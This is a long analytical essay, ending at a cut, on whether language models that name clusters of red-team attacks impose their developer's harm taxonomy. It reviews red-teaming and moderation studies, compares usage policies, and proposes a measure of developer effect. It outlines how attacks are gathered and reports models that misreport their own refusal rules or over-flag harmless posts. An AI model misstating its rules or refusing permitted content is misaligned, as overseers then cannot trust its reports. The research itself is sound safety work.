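# Do labelling models impose their developer's harm taxonomy?

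## How red-team attacks are grouped and named

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out where it fails. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developer. An attack on a language model is usually text, either a question or a whole conversation, written to get the model to reply with something it should not, such as instructions for a crime. The writer may be a paid crowdworker, a specialist in chemistry or law, or another language model.

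The first reason Ahmad and colleagues give for doing this is to discover new risks. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted when it answered. They write that after a round of testing, the team has to work out which examples its existing policies cover. Where no policy applies, the team has to decide whether to write one or change the behaviour it wants from the model.

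That decision depends on somebody noticing that an example falls outside the existing rules. A person can read fifty transcripts, but nobody will read tens of thousands. A new hazard is also hard to recognise in a single transcript, because a strange reply looks like an accident until the reader sees forty of the same sort. So the attacks need sorting first.

### From attack to heading

The usual procedure has five steps: summarise each text, turn the summary into a vector, group nearby vectors, name each group, and gather the groups under broader headings. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gave the steps in this order for sorting ordinary user conversations. A language model makes judgements in words when it summarises the texts, names the groups and chooses the broader headings, but it need not do so when the vectors are grouped. Other teams leave out some of the steps.

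An attack can run over several turns and contain a good deal that has nothing to do with its aim, so a language model first condenses it to a sentence or two. Even this takes some judgement. One question in a dataset from IBM, which Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, describe, asks how to use social media to spread false rumours about one's competitors. A summary could present that as a request about disinformation, about defamation or about unfair competition, and all three would be accurate. (Kour and colleagues skipped the summary, since their attacks are single questions.)

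Next, an embedding model turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The common measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way; the cosine distance is 1 minus this. An embedding model writes no names. It does settle what counts as alike, though, and if the novelty of an attack lies in something that barely affects the vector, the attack will land among familiar ones before anybody has named anything.

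An algorithm then groups the vectors by distance. In k-means, the analyst picks a number k and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN instead group vectors that lie in crowded regions. They determine the number of groups automatically and leave outlying vectors ungrouped. Both approaches produce clusters, which are groups of texts that an algorithm has put together because they are similar.

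*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) is a typical case. It used HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of 15, to group the vectors of successful attacks on Llama-3-70B. This produced 14 clusters of requests and 9 of tactics, such as role-playing and obfuscation. A more aggressive setting of the attack generator produced more successful attacks and 24 clusters of requests. With a minimum cluster size of 15, a new hazard that appears in only a dozen attacks cannot form its own cluster, whichever model names the clusters.

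A model's judgement can still enter the grouping if the designers want it there. Kour and colleagues were looking for regions where attacks succeed, so one of their methods adds a harm score to the distance between attacks i and j:

d(i, j) = d_S(i, j) + λ(h_i + h_j)

Here d_S is the cosine distance, h_i is a score between 0 and 1 for how harmless the target model's reply to attack i was, and λ is a constant set at 0.1. Failed attacks have high scores, which moves them away from all other attacks, while successful ones stay close together. The scores came from a separate model that approximates human preferences between replies, so the clusters depend partly on how that model scores harm.

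A labelling model, which is a language model that assigns a category or name to a text or group of texts, names each cluster of attacks. Its prompt usually has room for only a sample of the cluster. Kour and colleagues started with the most central attack, then repeatedly added the attack farthest from the average of those already chosen, so that the sample would cover the cluster's full spread. The model dial-flant5-xl then wrote a short title from the sample. The name depends largely on which shared feature the model treats as the main one. A sample of questions about rumours, fake reviews and forged complaints might get a name about lying, business rivalry or social media.

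When there are hundreds or thousands of names, the labelling model also helps group them under broader headings. Often a second round of grouping is used to suggest which names belong together. Questions about poisoning a neighbour's dog could go under violence, cruelty or crime. If the model works from the cluster names alone, a mistake in a name carries over into the heading above it.

Kour and colleagues give a reason to cluster attacks even when a team already has a good list of harm classes. They had sorted their own attacks into seven classes, and found that the regions where a model was weak typically crossed the boundaries between classes. They also compared the clusters with the classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Their preferred algorithm scored between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the model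 under attack. These scores are probably low partly because the algorithm makes many small clusters, and splitting one class into several pieces lowers the index even if no piece crosses a boundary. Kour and colleagues also treated a higher score as a sign of better clusters, which is slightly odd for a method meant to find what the classes miss.

Ideas about harm can also enter before the first step, through the choice of attacks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who do this work, reports that those who reuse an older dataset often inherit its definitions of harm. One participant selected attacks with OpenAI's moderation tool, then kept only those whose replies were judged harmful by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Another dropped 100 copyright prompts from a benchmark because he disagreed with how it labelled copyright violation. Kour and colleagues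 generated part of their dataset from a list of 94 offences on Wikipedia. Any attack left out of a dataset will be missing from the clusters before the labelling model is used.

### When people wrote the names

People named the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues). The study collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who tried to make a range of Anthropic's models behave badly in conversation. The researchers suggested a few topics but deliberately did not define "harmful". About 80 per cent of the attacks came from some 50 of the workers, so an apparent theme in the data may sometimes be one person's habit.

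To map the attacks, the researchers represented each transcript as a vector by averaging activity at the 48th layer of their own 52-billion-parameter language model over the whole text. They used an algorithm called UMAP to reduce the vectors to two dimensions, which placed attacks that the model represented similarly near one another. They then annotated attacks by hand, drew ellipses around groups of points that shared a theme, and named each group.

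The map has about two dozen names, which also appear in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a short memo that summarises the study. They include "theft", "piracy", "doxxing", "animal abuse", "harmful health information" and "offensive terms starting with given letter". The list is uneven ("crime" appears alongside "theft" and "identity theft", "profanity" alongside "profane jokes"), and nobody would design a list this way. The name "offensive terms starting with given letter" presumably comes from a trick that Ganguli and colleagues describe, in which workers finished more tasks per hour by reusing one template, asking for an insulting term for X that starts with Y, and varying X and Y. The name describes how people made the attacks, which would have no place in a list of forbidden uses.

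Some of the patches surprised the researchers, including a small one of clever and subtle attempts to obtain misinformation and another about animal abuse. The researchers also found 916 attempts to extract personal information, and they filtered such material out of the public dataset.

Ganguli and colleagues also tried the opposite method on a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. Reviewers tagged each transcript with up to two of 20 fixed topics, which the researchers had compiled from published lists of harms, industry content moderation guidelines and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. "Discrimination & injustice" and "Hate speech & offensive language" were among the most common tags. "Other" was also common, even though the researchers had partly based the list on the same data. Ganguli and colleagues concluded from this that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to be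 comprehensive.

When the researchers compared four people's ratings of how successful attacks were, agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings were of success rather than topic, but they still give some reason for caution about treating any one person's reading of an attack as correct.

### Why language models took over

Language models now group and name red-team attacks, largely because of the volume. DeepMind (2022) proposed having a language model write the attacks because paying people to write them is expensive and limits the number and variety of failures they find. Machine-written attacks accumulate faster than people can read them. Cost is a second motive for using models, as Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. The third is to spare people disturbing material, and Ahmad and colleagues list psychological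 harm among the risks of red teaming. The 2022 study only weakly supports this motive. Its reviewers rated how upset the work made them at 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, though only 15 people answered the survey and they could skip any transcript after a preview.

### Where the words can come from

A labelling model can draw its names from several places, and five terms keep them apart.

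- A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what its models may not be used for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids disrupting power grids and other critical infrastructure.
- A harm taxonomy is a list of kinds of harm, with definitions, for sorting cases. The one in *HarmProfile* (2026) has 15 categories, "Privacy" and "Cyber Offense" among them, and 57 subcategories.
- A closed list is a fixed set of categories from which the labelling model must choose, as when a prompt sets out those 15 categories and demands one of them.
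- Open-ended naming means asking the labelling model to write a name of its own, with no list supplied, as Kour and colleagues did with their clusters.
- A residual category is the "other" or "none of these" option in a closed list, like the "Other" tag in the 2022 study.

Usage policies and harm taxonomies overlap a good deal, but a policy sets out what a company will act on, while a taxonomy is supposed to describe harms whether or not anyone forbids them. A policy can therefore include rules that have little to do with the dangers of AI, such as Anthropic's rule against paying for the service with a stolen card. A taxonomy can still have gaps. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a language model to build a taxonomy from social media posts, with no starting list. The result includes harms missing from an expert taxonomy from MIT, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.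 Anthropic says it will update its policy as it learns about unanticipated risks, and cluster names are one place where Anthropic or any other developer might find them.

A labelling model trained on its developer's rules about harmful use may assign a cluster of attacks to one of the developer's categories even when the attacks show a hazard the developer had not thought of. An analyst who reads only the cluster names would then see a familiar category and have no reason to look further.

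## What it would mean for a model to impose a taxonomy

In an invented example, a cluster holds forty attacks that get a chatbot to speak as the user's dead mother and plead with the user not to log off. The danger is mostly to the user, who may find it hard to stop. The labelling model names the cluster "impersonation". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits impersonating people, living or dead, but only when the impersonation is undisclosed and intended to deceive. The user here asked for the performance and knows it is one. The name is a forced fit, meaning that the model has put the attacks into a category whose definition they do not meet because it was not given a better one and did not generate one.

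The claim that a model imposes its developer's taxonomy is causal. It means that if the developer had trained the same model on different rules, the model would have given the same cluster a different name. A poor name does not show this, because "impersonation" is an ordinary word that a tired person might have chosen too.

### The argument in four steps

The worry gets from a usage policy to a missed hazard as follows.

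1. Training on a developer's rules leaves the developer's categories in the model.
2. Those categories persist when the prompt supplies different ones.
3. They shape the names when the prompt supplies none.
4. As a result, analysts miss hazards that the developer had not thought of.

An analyst who supplies a closed list should worry if the developer's categories still influence the model's labels, while one who asks the model to name categories itself should worry if it defaults to the developer's. Either could happen without the other, so an experiment in which a model follows a supplied list faithfully is weak evidence about the names it would write without one.

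The easiest part to accept is that training leaves some trace. A developer that wants its model to refuse certain requests has to teach it which ones, by methods the next section describes. But a model can learn a set of categories without using them for every task, just as a tax inspector can describe a house without using the tax code.

A small case hints that a model can apply categories from its training even when the prompt doesn't list them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated evaluators judge the same replies to red-team attacks. Llama-3 had answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, flagged the story for violence. Llama Guard's prompt left out the usual list of hazard categories, so the category presumably came from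 its training. This is only weak evidence about how models name clusters. Meta built Llama Guard to sort text into those categories, so it had much more training on them than a general-purpose labelling model gets, and it was judging a single reply rather than naming a cluster.

The last step depends on people as much as on models. A forced fit hides a hazard only if nobody reads the transcripts in the cluster, and an analyst who read five of the forty about dead mothers would probably notice it. Hazards can also go missing when the rest of the argument is false. A model that had never been exposed to a usage policy could still write "impersonation", and the hazard would be just as hard to find. Missing hazards are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that a developer's taxonomy is the cause.

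### Other reasons for a policy-like name

A name that reads like a policy heading may simply be correct. Researchers often write or choose attacks with a harm taxonomy in hand, and attacks written to fill a "fraud" category will form a cluster that deserves the name "fraud". Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 reused an existing taxonomy of risks, while only four proposed one. (Their search covered papers from major conferences and may have missed industry reports.)

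The name may have come from the prompt. If the instructions mention "policy violations" or give "hate speech" as an example of a good name, almost any model is likely to answer in that style, whoever trained it.

The category may also be in common use. Words such as "fraud" and "harassment" were in law and ordinary speech long before any AI company wrote a policy. Some categories that sound more specialised are shared too. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, tests chatbots against a list of 12 hazards. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines each hazard and sorts them into three groups. Five can cause physical harm: indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas, violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sex-related crimes. Five more are nonphysical: hate, defamation, privacy, nonviolent crimes and intellectual property. The remaining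 two, sexual content and specialised advice (on elections, money, health or law), are harmful only in some contexts. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) lists all 14 categories in Meta's Llama Guard, and 12 of them match the MLCommons list almost word for word. Few people would come up with the phrase "specialised advice" on their own, but a labelling model that used it could have picked it up from Meta, MLCommons or any dataset that borrowed from either.

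These explanations are hard to separate in one published set of cluster names. Ghosh and colleagues used k-means to sort MLCommons' test prompts into 13 clusters, and GPT-4 named them. It called two clusters "violent crimes" and two others "intellectual property", and both names are on the MLCommons list. The names are probably accurate, because MLCommons had commissioned equal numbers of prompts for each of the 12 hazards. But GPT-4 may also have had the list in its prompt, which the plot's caption does not rule out. Both names are also everyday phrases that GPT-4 could have chosen without the list.

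Two names are used twice, so the 13 clusters have at most 11 different names, and at least one of the 12 hazards has no cluster named after it. K-means may have merged that hazard with a neighbouring one, or GPT-4 may have applied a familiar name too broadly. Someone would have to read the prompts in the clusters that share a name to find out which happened.

### How far the developers' lists differ

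It matters how much developers' lists of harms differ. If the lists were all the same, models trained on different developers' rules would write the same policy-like names, and we couldn't tell by comparing the models whose rules were responsible.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the most thorough comparison, though it is now historical. It covers eight government policies, from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers. The researchers went through every line by hand because they worried that language models would invent content. They identified 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 broader categories and then into larger groups still. To compare companies, they arranged the 16 company policies into 13 sets.

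All 13 sets mention harassment, unauthorised privacy violations, types of sensitive data and unlawful activity in general. Only DeepSeek and Baidu named offensive language, disruption of social order, unfair market practices or fraudulent schemes as the taxonomy defines them, and the researchers suggest that Chinese regulation may explain this. Only Stability AI named non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI named deterring people from democratic participation. No company named the disempowerment of workers, which includes undue surveillance and worse jobs, although a 2023 US executive order did.

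Companies that agree on a broad category can still disagree about what it covers. The taxonomy divides harassment into 11 forms, from doxxing to trolling, and no company named more than six of them in its policy. Under "celebrating suffering", Mistral banned Holocaust denial, Cohere banned belittling victims, and DeepSeek and Baidu banned whitewashing wars of aggression. Companies probably vary more than the sample suggests, since the researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon and others whose policies were too general to analyse.

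Some of these gaps have since closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now forbid non-consensual intimate imagery, and Anthropic forbids content meant to suppress voter turnout. The gap around workers has narrowed less. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, restrict inferring people's emotions at work, and Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations about shifts, hours and pay. Neither company's policy has an entry for making jobs worse. A cluster of attacks about timing employees' toilet breaks would be a fair test of whether a labelling model imposes its developer's taxonomy, since the model could easily label the cluster "privacy" and leave out the part about work.

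The table compares three current usage policies with the MLCommons list on six kinds of conduct. Anthropic's policy is the version effective from 12 November 2026.

| Conduct | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | MLCommons list, from Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Its own section | One entry | Not named | A category for indiscriminate weapons; illegal firearms come under nonviolent crimes |
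| Sexual content about consenting adults | Its own section | No entry | One entry | A category that users of the standard can leave out |
| Disinformation unrelated to elections | Its own section | No entry; the nearest is "deceit" | Part of one of four headings | No category; defamation covers falsehoods about living people |
| Cruelty to animals | Named in two sections | Not named | Not named | Part of violent crimes |
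| Real-money gambling | Not named | One entry | Not named | Not named |
| Cruelty to AI models | One entry | Not named | Not named | Not named |

A company may still prohibit conduct that is absent from the table. All three policies have a general rule against breaking the law, and Google's rules on terrorism and violence would cover most attacks about weapons. The policies differ in the words that a model could learn from them.

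The lists also put the same conduct in different categories. For example, many attacks in red-team datasets involve fake reviews. Anthropic mentions these in a section on deceptive campaigns, next to sockpuppets and astroturfing. OpenAI has no entry for them, and its closest one covers deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation. In Google's policy they would fall under misinformation and misleading activities, and on the MLCommons list probably under nonviolent crimes, which include fraud. It would be reasonable to suspect a developer effect if labelling models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google named the same cluster "inauthentic activity", "fraud" and "misinformation" respectively, but not if all three named it "fake reviews".

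Policies also change, so a comparison has to use the version in force when the developer trained the model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the rules on deceptive campaigns were previously spread across the policy's sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. A model trained under the older policy might classify a network of fake accounts under elections, while one trained under the new policy might not. The same revision ended a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. An older model could still treat such targeting as a kind of harm after its developer had stopped doing so.

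### Measuring a developer effect

The developer effect is the extent to which a model's labels match its own developer's categories more closely than other models' labels do. To measure it, two models name the same clusters from the same prompt. Human raters who do not know which model wrote which name then decide whether each name matches a category in each developer's taxonomy. Let S(m, T) be the share of model m's names that the raters can match to taxonomy T. For developers A and B, with models m_A and m_B and taxonomies T_A and T_B, the developer effect is

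D = [S(m_A, T_A) − S(m_A, T_B)] − [S(m_B, T_A) − S(m_B, T_B)].

Take some invented figures. Raters match 62 per cent of model A's names to A's taxonomy and 50 per cent to B's. They match 58 per cent of model B's names to A's taxonomy and 56 per cent to B's. Then

D = (0.62 − 0.50) − (0.58 − 0.56) = 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10.

Some of the 12-point gap for model A may arise because A's taxonomy is broader or suits these attacks better, rather than from A's influence. Model B's names also fit A's taxonomy two points better than B's own, although there is no special reason to expect model B to favour A. Subtracting those two points from the 12 removes the advantage A's taxonomy has with any model. It also removes the effect of any general tendency of one model to write policy-like names, since that would raise the model's match with both taxonomies.

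Rearranging the terms gives another way to read the result:

D = [S(m_A, T_A) − S(m_B, T_A)] + [S(m_B, T_B) − S(m_A, T_B)] = 0.04 + 0.06.

Each bracket is a home advantage, meaning one model's lead over the other on its own taxonomy. Model A leads by four points on A's taxonomy, and model B leads by six on B's. D is the sum of the two leads, so a D of 0.10 means an average advantage of five points.

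This design handles the rival explanations fairly well. If the attacks really belong in a category, both models should put them there. A suggestive prompt affects both models, and a category that everybody shares counts equally for T_A and T_B. The raters need a rule about catch-all entries, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibit illegal activity in general, and a rater who accepted that as a match could fit nearly every crime to every policy.

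A real study would need hundreds of clusters. When the shares are near one half and independent of one another, the standard error of D with n clusters is about 1/√n. With 100 clusters that is 0.10, as large as the invented effect. The true error is probably smaller, because the raters judge the same names against both taxonomies and the shares tend to rise and fall together. Even so, the 14 clusters of requests in *Adaptive Instruction Composition* would be far too few.

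An average over all clusters can also hide a strong effect in a few. Suppose the taxonomies differ on only one cluster in twenty, and on those clusters each model always writes a name that fits its own developer's taxonomy and not the other's. If the models agree everywhere else, D is again 0.10 (0.05 from each model). A slight lean across the whole dataset would give the same number. Researchers would learn more by choosing the clusters where the taxonomies disagree before seeing any names, then computing D separately for those clusters.

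A D of zero does not necessarily mean that the models' names capture a new hazard. Two developers with similar rules could train models that both call the dead-mother attacks "impersonation", which would show no developer effect but leave the hazard out of the names. D measures whose categories a model favours. Testing whether the names capture a new hazard requires clusters whose contents the researchers already know.

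Comparing one model before and after safety training would be cleaner still. Models from different developers differ in much besides their usage policies, including size, training text and habits of style, and the subtraction does not remove all of this. Suppose model B likes short, blunt names and B's policy happens to consist of short, blunt entries. Raters might then match more of B's names to B's policy even if the policy had never entered its training. With a single model the calculation becomes

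[S(after, T_A) − S(after, T_B)] − [S(before, T_A) − S(before, T_B)],

where A is the model's own developer and "before" and "after" are copies that differ only in their safety training. A positive result would be much harder to blame on anything else. The "before" copy would have to be able to follow instructions, or it would not produce usable names, and usually only the developer has such a copy. It would not be entirely innocent of policies either, as it may have read published ones on the web.

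No published experiment appears to have made either comparison on the names of red-team clusters. The closest study, by Wan and colleagues, also held the material fixed and varied the model that judged it, but its evaluators only classified replies as harmful or not. OpenAI's moderation tool, whose taxonomy has no category for misinformation, missed 35 of the 48 replies that a single human annotator had counted as successful attacks, and 23 of those 35 answered requests for misinformation. A gap in the taxonomy would be expected to produce this pattern. But the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a reply is a clear case of the behaviour requested, also missed at least 14 replies to misinformation requests, so the missing category may not be the whole explanation. A different annotator might also have counted fewer of the fake news stories as harmful.

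## How a usage policy gets into a model, and whether another can replace it

Developers train models on their rules by several methods, which differ in how much of a policy's wording the model sees. This difference matters for cluster names because a model could learn exactly which requests to refuse without learning what its developer's policy calls them.

### Routes from the policy to the weights

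The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read two replies to the same request and choose the better one, following guidelines that the developer has written with its policy in mind. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices. If it scores replies a and b as r(a) and r(b), its estimate of the chance that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

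The developer then adjusts the main model so that its replies get higher scores. Suppose the guidelines discuss fake reviews under the heading "deception". The rater's choice records only which reply was better, not the heading. The model can therefore learn to decline requests for fake reviews without being told which category the policy puts them in. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, makes the general point that this training shapes a model's behaviour without making the resulting policy explicit.

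In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model does part of the rating. The developer writes a short list of principles in plain language, and the model uses the list to judge replies during training. The judging model has the principles in its prompt, but the model being trained learns mostly from the verdicts. Mittal warns against treating such a list as a description of what the trained model has learned.

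OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a policy more directly. A model first reasons about requests with the text of the safety rules in its prompt. OpenAI then trains a model to produce the same kind of reasoning without the rules in the prompt, so that it has to recall them. This model learns to write text containing the policy's own terms, which makes it more plausible that they would later appear in a cluster name.

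Safety classifiers are trained on a harm taxonomy more directly than other models are. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard on texts labelled with Meta's own taxonomy, and the model learned to answer "safe", or "unsafe" with a category code. The general-purpose models that usually name clusters have instead been trained in one or more of the other, less direct ways, so results from Llama Guard are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

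### Asking models to state their rules

If training left a clear policy in a model, asking the model might reveal it. Mittal tried this with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, all from 2024 or 2025. The audit used 45 categories of harm from SORRY-Bench, a published set of harmful requests. For each category, Mittal asked the model what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies and whether the framing of a request matters. Mittal then had the model state its policy in one sentence.

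Another model sorted the answers into types. An absolute rule has no exceptions. A conditional rule allows some requests, for instance those with an educational purpose, and an adaptive rule also depends on framing, such as whether the request is for fiction. Answers too vague to test counted as opaque. Mittal then sent the models real requests in fresh conversations that did not mention the stated rules. The consistency score for a model in one category is

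consistency = (responses that match the stated rule) / (responses for which the rule makes a prediction).

The audit covered 47,496 responses. Average consistency was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.545 for GPT-4.1, 0.294 for DeepSeek and 0.245 for Llama. Llama stated an absolute rule in 36 of the 45 categories. For every model, the most common mismatch was stating an absolute refusal and then complying.

DeepSeek's answers on "religious proselytizing" show how this can happen. It stated that it always refuses such requests, but it wrote a cheerful Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked, and it complied with all ten of the original requests in that category. Refusing these would be an odd rule for a chatbot, and DeepSeek may well have made it up when asked for its "safety policy" on the subject, since the question presupposes that it has one. If models improvise rules like this, the low scores do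 not mean that they are breaking a policy learned in training.

The same doubt applies to the comparison between models. The four models all stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories, and Mittal concludes that safety training does not converge on a shared policy. Some of that disagreement probably comes from differences in how the models describe themselves. GPT-4.1 gave adaptive rules in 32 categories, while DeepSeek and Llama mostly gave absolute ones.

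Two details of the method also affect the scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted the rules and was also one of the four models under test, although Mittal describes the sorting model as external to them. GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with it on 156 of 180 rules, and 18 of the 24 disagreements concerned o4-mini. Mittal also reached the models through Microsoft's Azure service and counted a block by Azure's content filter as a refusal, so the filter may account for part of o4-mini's high score.

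The refusals depended heavily on wording. GPT-4.1 refused 67 per cent of the original SORRY-Bench requests but only 23 per cent of the altered versions, which included misspellings, dialect and translations. The refusal rate for o4-mini fell from 94 to 75 per cent. Refusals that vary this much with wording do not look like the result of applying a written rule.

An analyst therefore cannot learn much by asking a labelling model whether it uses its developer's categories. The audit also does not show which categories the models would have used unprompted, because Mittal supplied all 45.

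### Putting a new policy in the prompt

A more useful test is to give a model somebody else's policy and look at its labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) did this with posts from the social network Bluesky. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four groups of 1,000: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and posts from organisations such as news outlets and universities. Many posts include images. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's definitions of nine harms, among them "rude", "threat" and "self-harm", and a third settled disagreements.

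Harmful posts are rare in a random sample. A model that flagged nothing would be right about 97 per cent of the time, so accuracy says little. Majumdar and colleagues used F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when both are high. It is also fragile here. The annotators judged 2.7 per cent of the random posts unsafe, which would be 27 posts, but an appendix gives 2.4 per cent, and the published scores fit 24 unsafe posts among 988. On that basis the percentages translate into these counts:

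| Model | Policy in the prompt | Posts flagged | Flagged posts that were unsafe | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own taxonomy | 114 | 10 of 24 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 74 | 12 of 24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 66 | 20 of 24 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 338 | 23 of 24 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small | Bluesky's | 96 | 21 of 24 | 0.35 |

Majumdar and colleagues treat Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, as Llama Guard's base. They emphasise the gap between 0.14 and 0.44, but that compares Llama Guard under its own taxonomy with Scout under Bluesky's policy. With Bluesky's policy in both prompts, the gap is between 0.24 and 0.44, mostly because Scout caught eight more unsafe posts than Llama Guard.

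The results are more reliable for the posts Bluesky had already labelled, because the annotators judged 83.7 per cent of them unsafe. Llama Guard's recall on this group was 0.53 under its own taxonomy and only 0.61 under Bluesky's policy, against 0.96 for Scout. Even with Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard missed more than a third of the unsafe posts. It often missed rude posts, gore and non-explicit nudity, although Bluesky's policy says to label all of these. Llama Guard's own taxonomy has no category for rudeness or gore. We would expect these misses if the categories a model is trained on persist when the prompt supplies different ones.

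The new policy had a larger effect on false alarms. Llama Guard flagged 15.3 per cent of the harmless posts from organisations under its own taxonomy and 4.5 per cent under Bluesky's policy. Scout flagged 2 per cent. The policy in the prompt therefore partly displaced Llama Guard's own taxonomy, but it was better at stopping the model from flagging things than at making it flag new ones.

Safety training may not explain the whole gap between Llama Guard and Scout, because Scout is also much larger than Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Their prompts may also have differed. Majumdar and colleagues write that Llama Guard received the complete policy, but an appendix shows that it received the labels and detailed rules without the community guidelines, which give the reasons behind them.

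Mistral trained Shieldstral to apply whatever policy it is given, so a fixed taxonomy cannot explain its low F1. It caught nearly every unsafe post but also flagged a third of all random posts. The researchers asked it ten separate questions about each post, one for each harm label and one for other unsafe content. A single "yes" flagged the post, so the model had ten chances to flag a safe post by mistake. Shieldstral is also smaller than the Mistral model in the comparison, with 3 billion parameters rather than 24 billion.

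### General-purpose models under the same policy

The models that analysts would use to name clusters did better. On the random posts, with the full policy in the prompt, F1 was 0.60 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.52 for both Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22.

When the policy gave only short definitions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the annotators had. Adding detailed rules roughly halved their flagging rates and improved F1 by up to 25 per cent. Under one rule, for example, crude language is not "rude" if it is aimed at a situation rather than a person. A model that applied only its own idea of rudeness would not have changed its labels in response to such a rule, so the improvement is decent evidence that general-purpose models take a supplied policy into account.

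The results are weaker evidence about how the models would label content without being given a set of labels. Every prompt contained at least Bluesky's labels, so the results don't show which categories the models would have used by default. The prompt also included a residual category, "other-unsafe", with instructions to use it only as a last resort and to prefer any other label that generally fits. These instructions would probably have led the models to put an unfamiliar hazard under a familiar label.

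The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with examples of Bluesky's past decisions. Gemini did about as well with ten typical examples per label (F1 0.59). But when they chose examples similar to the post under review, the share of random posts falsely flagged across ten models rose from 13.6 to 28.7 per cent, with many labelled "rude". Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models were matching surface features of the examples. Putting sample names in a cluster-naming prompt carries a similar risk.

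A usage policy can also affect labels through filters outside the model. When the prompts contained example posts, Google's service blocked 11.4 per cent of requests about posts that Bluesky had labelled, before Gemini produced any answer. Clusters of red-team attacks are full of text that triggers such filters, and a blocked cluster gets no name.

### Agreement between developers' models

If each developer's taxonomy strongly influenced labels, models from different developers should often disagree, even with the same policy in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Gemma and Qwen, the pair that agreed most, scored 0.78 on the posts that Bluesky had labelled and higher on the other groups. With typical examples instead of detailed rules, Gemma and Gemini reached 0.82, but both come from Google.

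When Gemma and Qwen disagreed, they mostly chose similar labels. Qwen often gave the label "porn" to posts that Gemma had labelled "sexual" or "figurative" (Bluesky's label for sexual cartoons). They also differed on political posts. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma labelled it a threat, and Qwen labelled it safe.

The researchers then asked both models to quote the parts of the policy behind their decisions. Each model cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. The correlation between the two models' rankings of the rules they cited was 0.82 when they chose the same label and 0.58 when they disagreed. The models gave these quotations after deciding, so they may be rationalisations, but they suggest that the models weighed the same policy differently. Two of the researchers who judged the disputed cases also had low agreement on which decision was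 better, at 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

None of this rules out a developer effect. Google and Alibaba may have trained their models on similar ideas of harm, which would make the models agree even without Bluesky's policy. But with a detailed policy in the prompt, these two models differ mostly in where they place the boundaries between labels.

### Training a model on policies that contradict each other

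Another way to address persistent categories is to train them out of the model. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier from the company Zentropi that takes any written policy and any text and answers 1 if the text falls under the policy and 0 if not. In its training method, called contradictory example training, the same text appears many times in the data with different policies and opposite labels.

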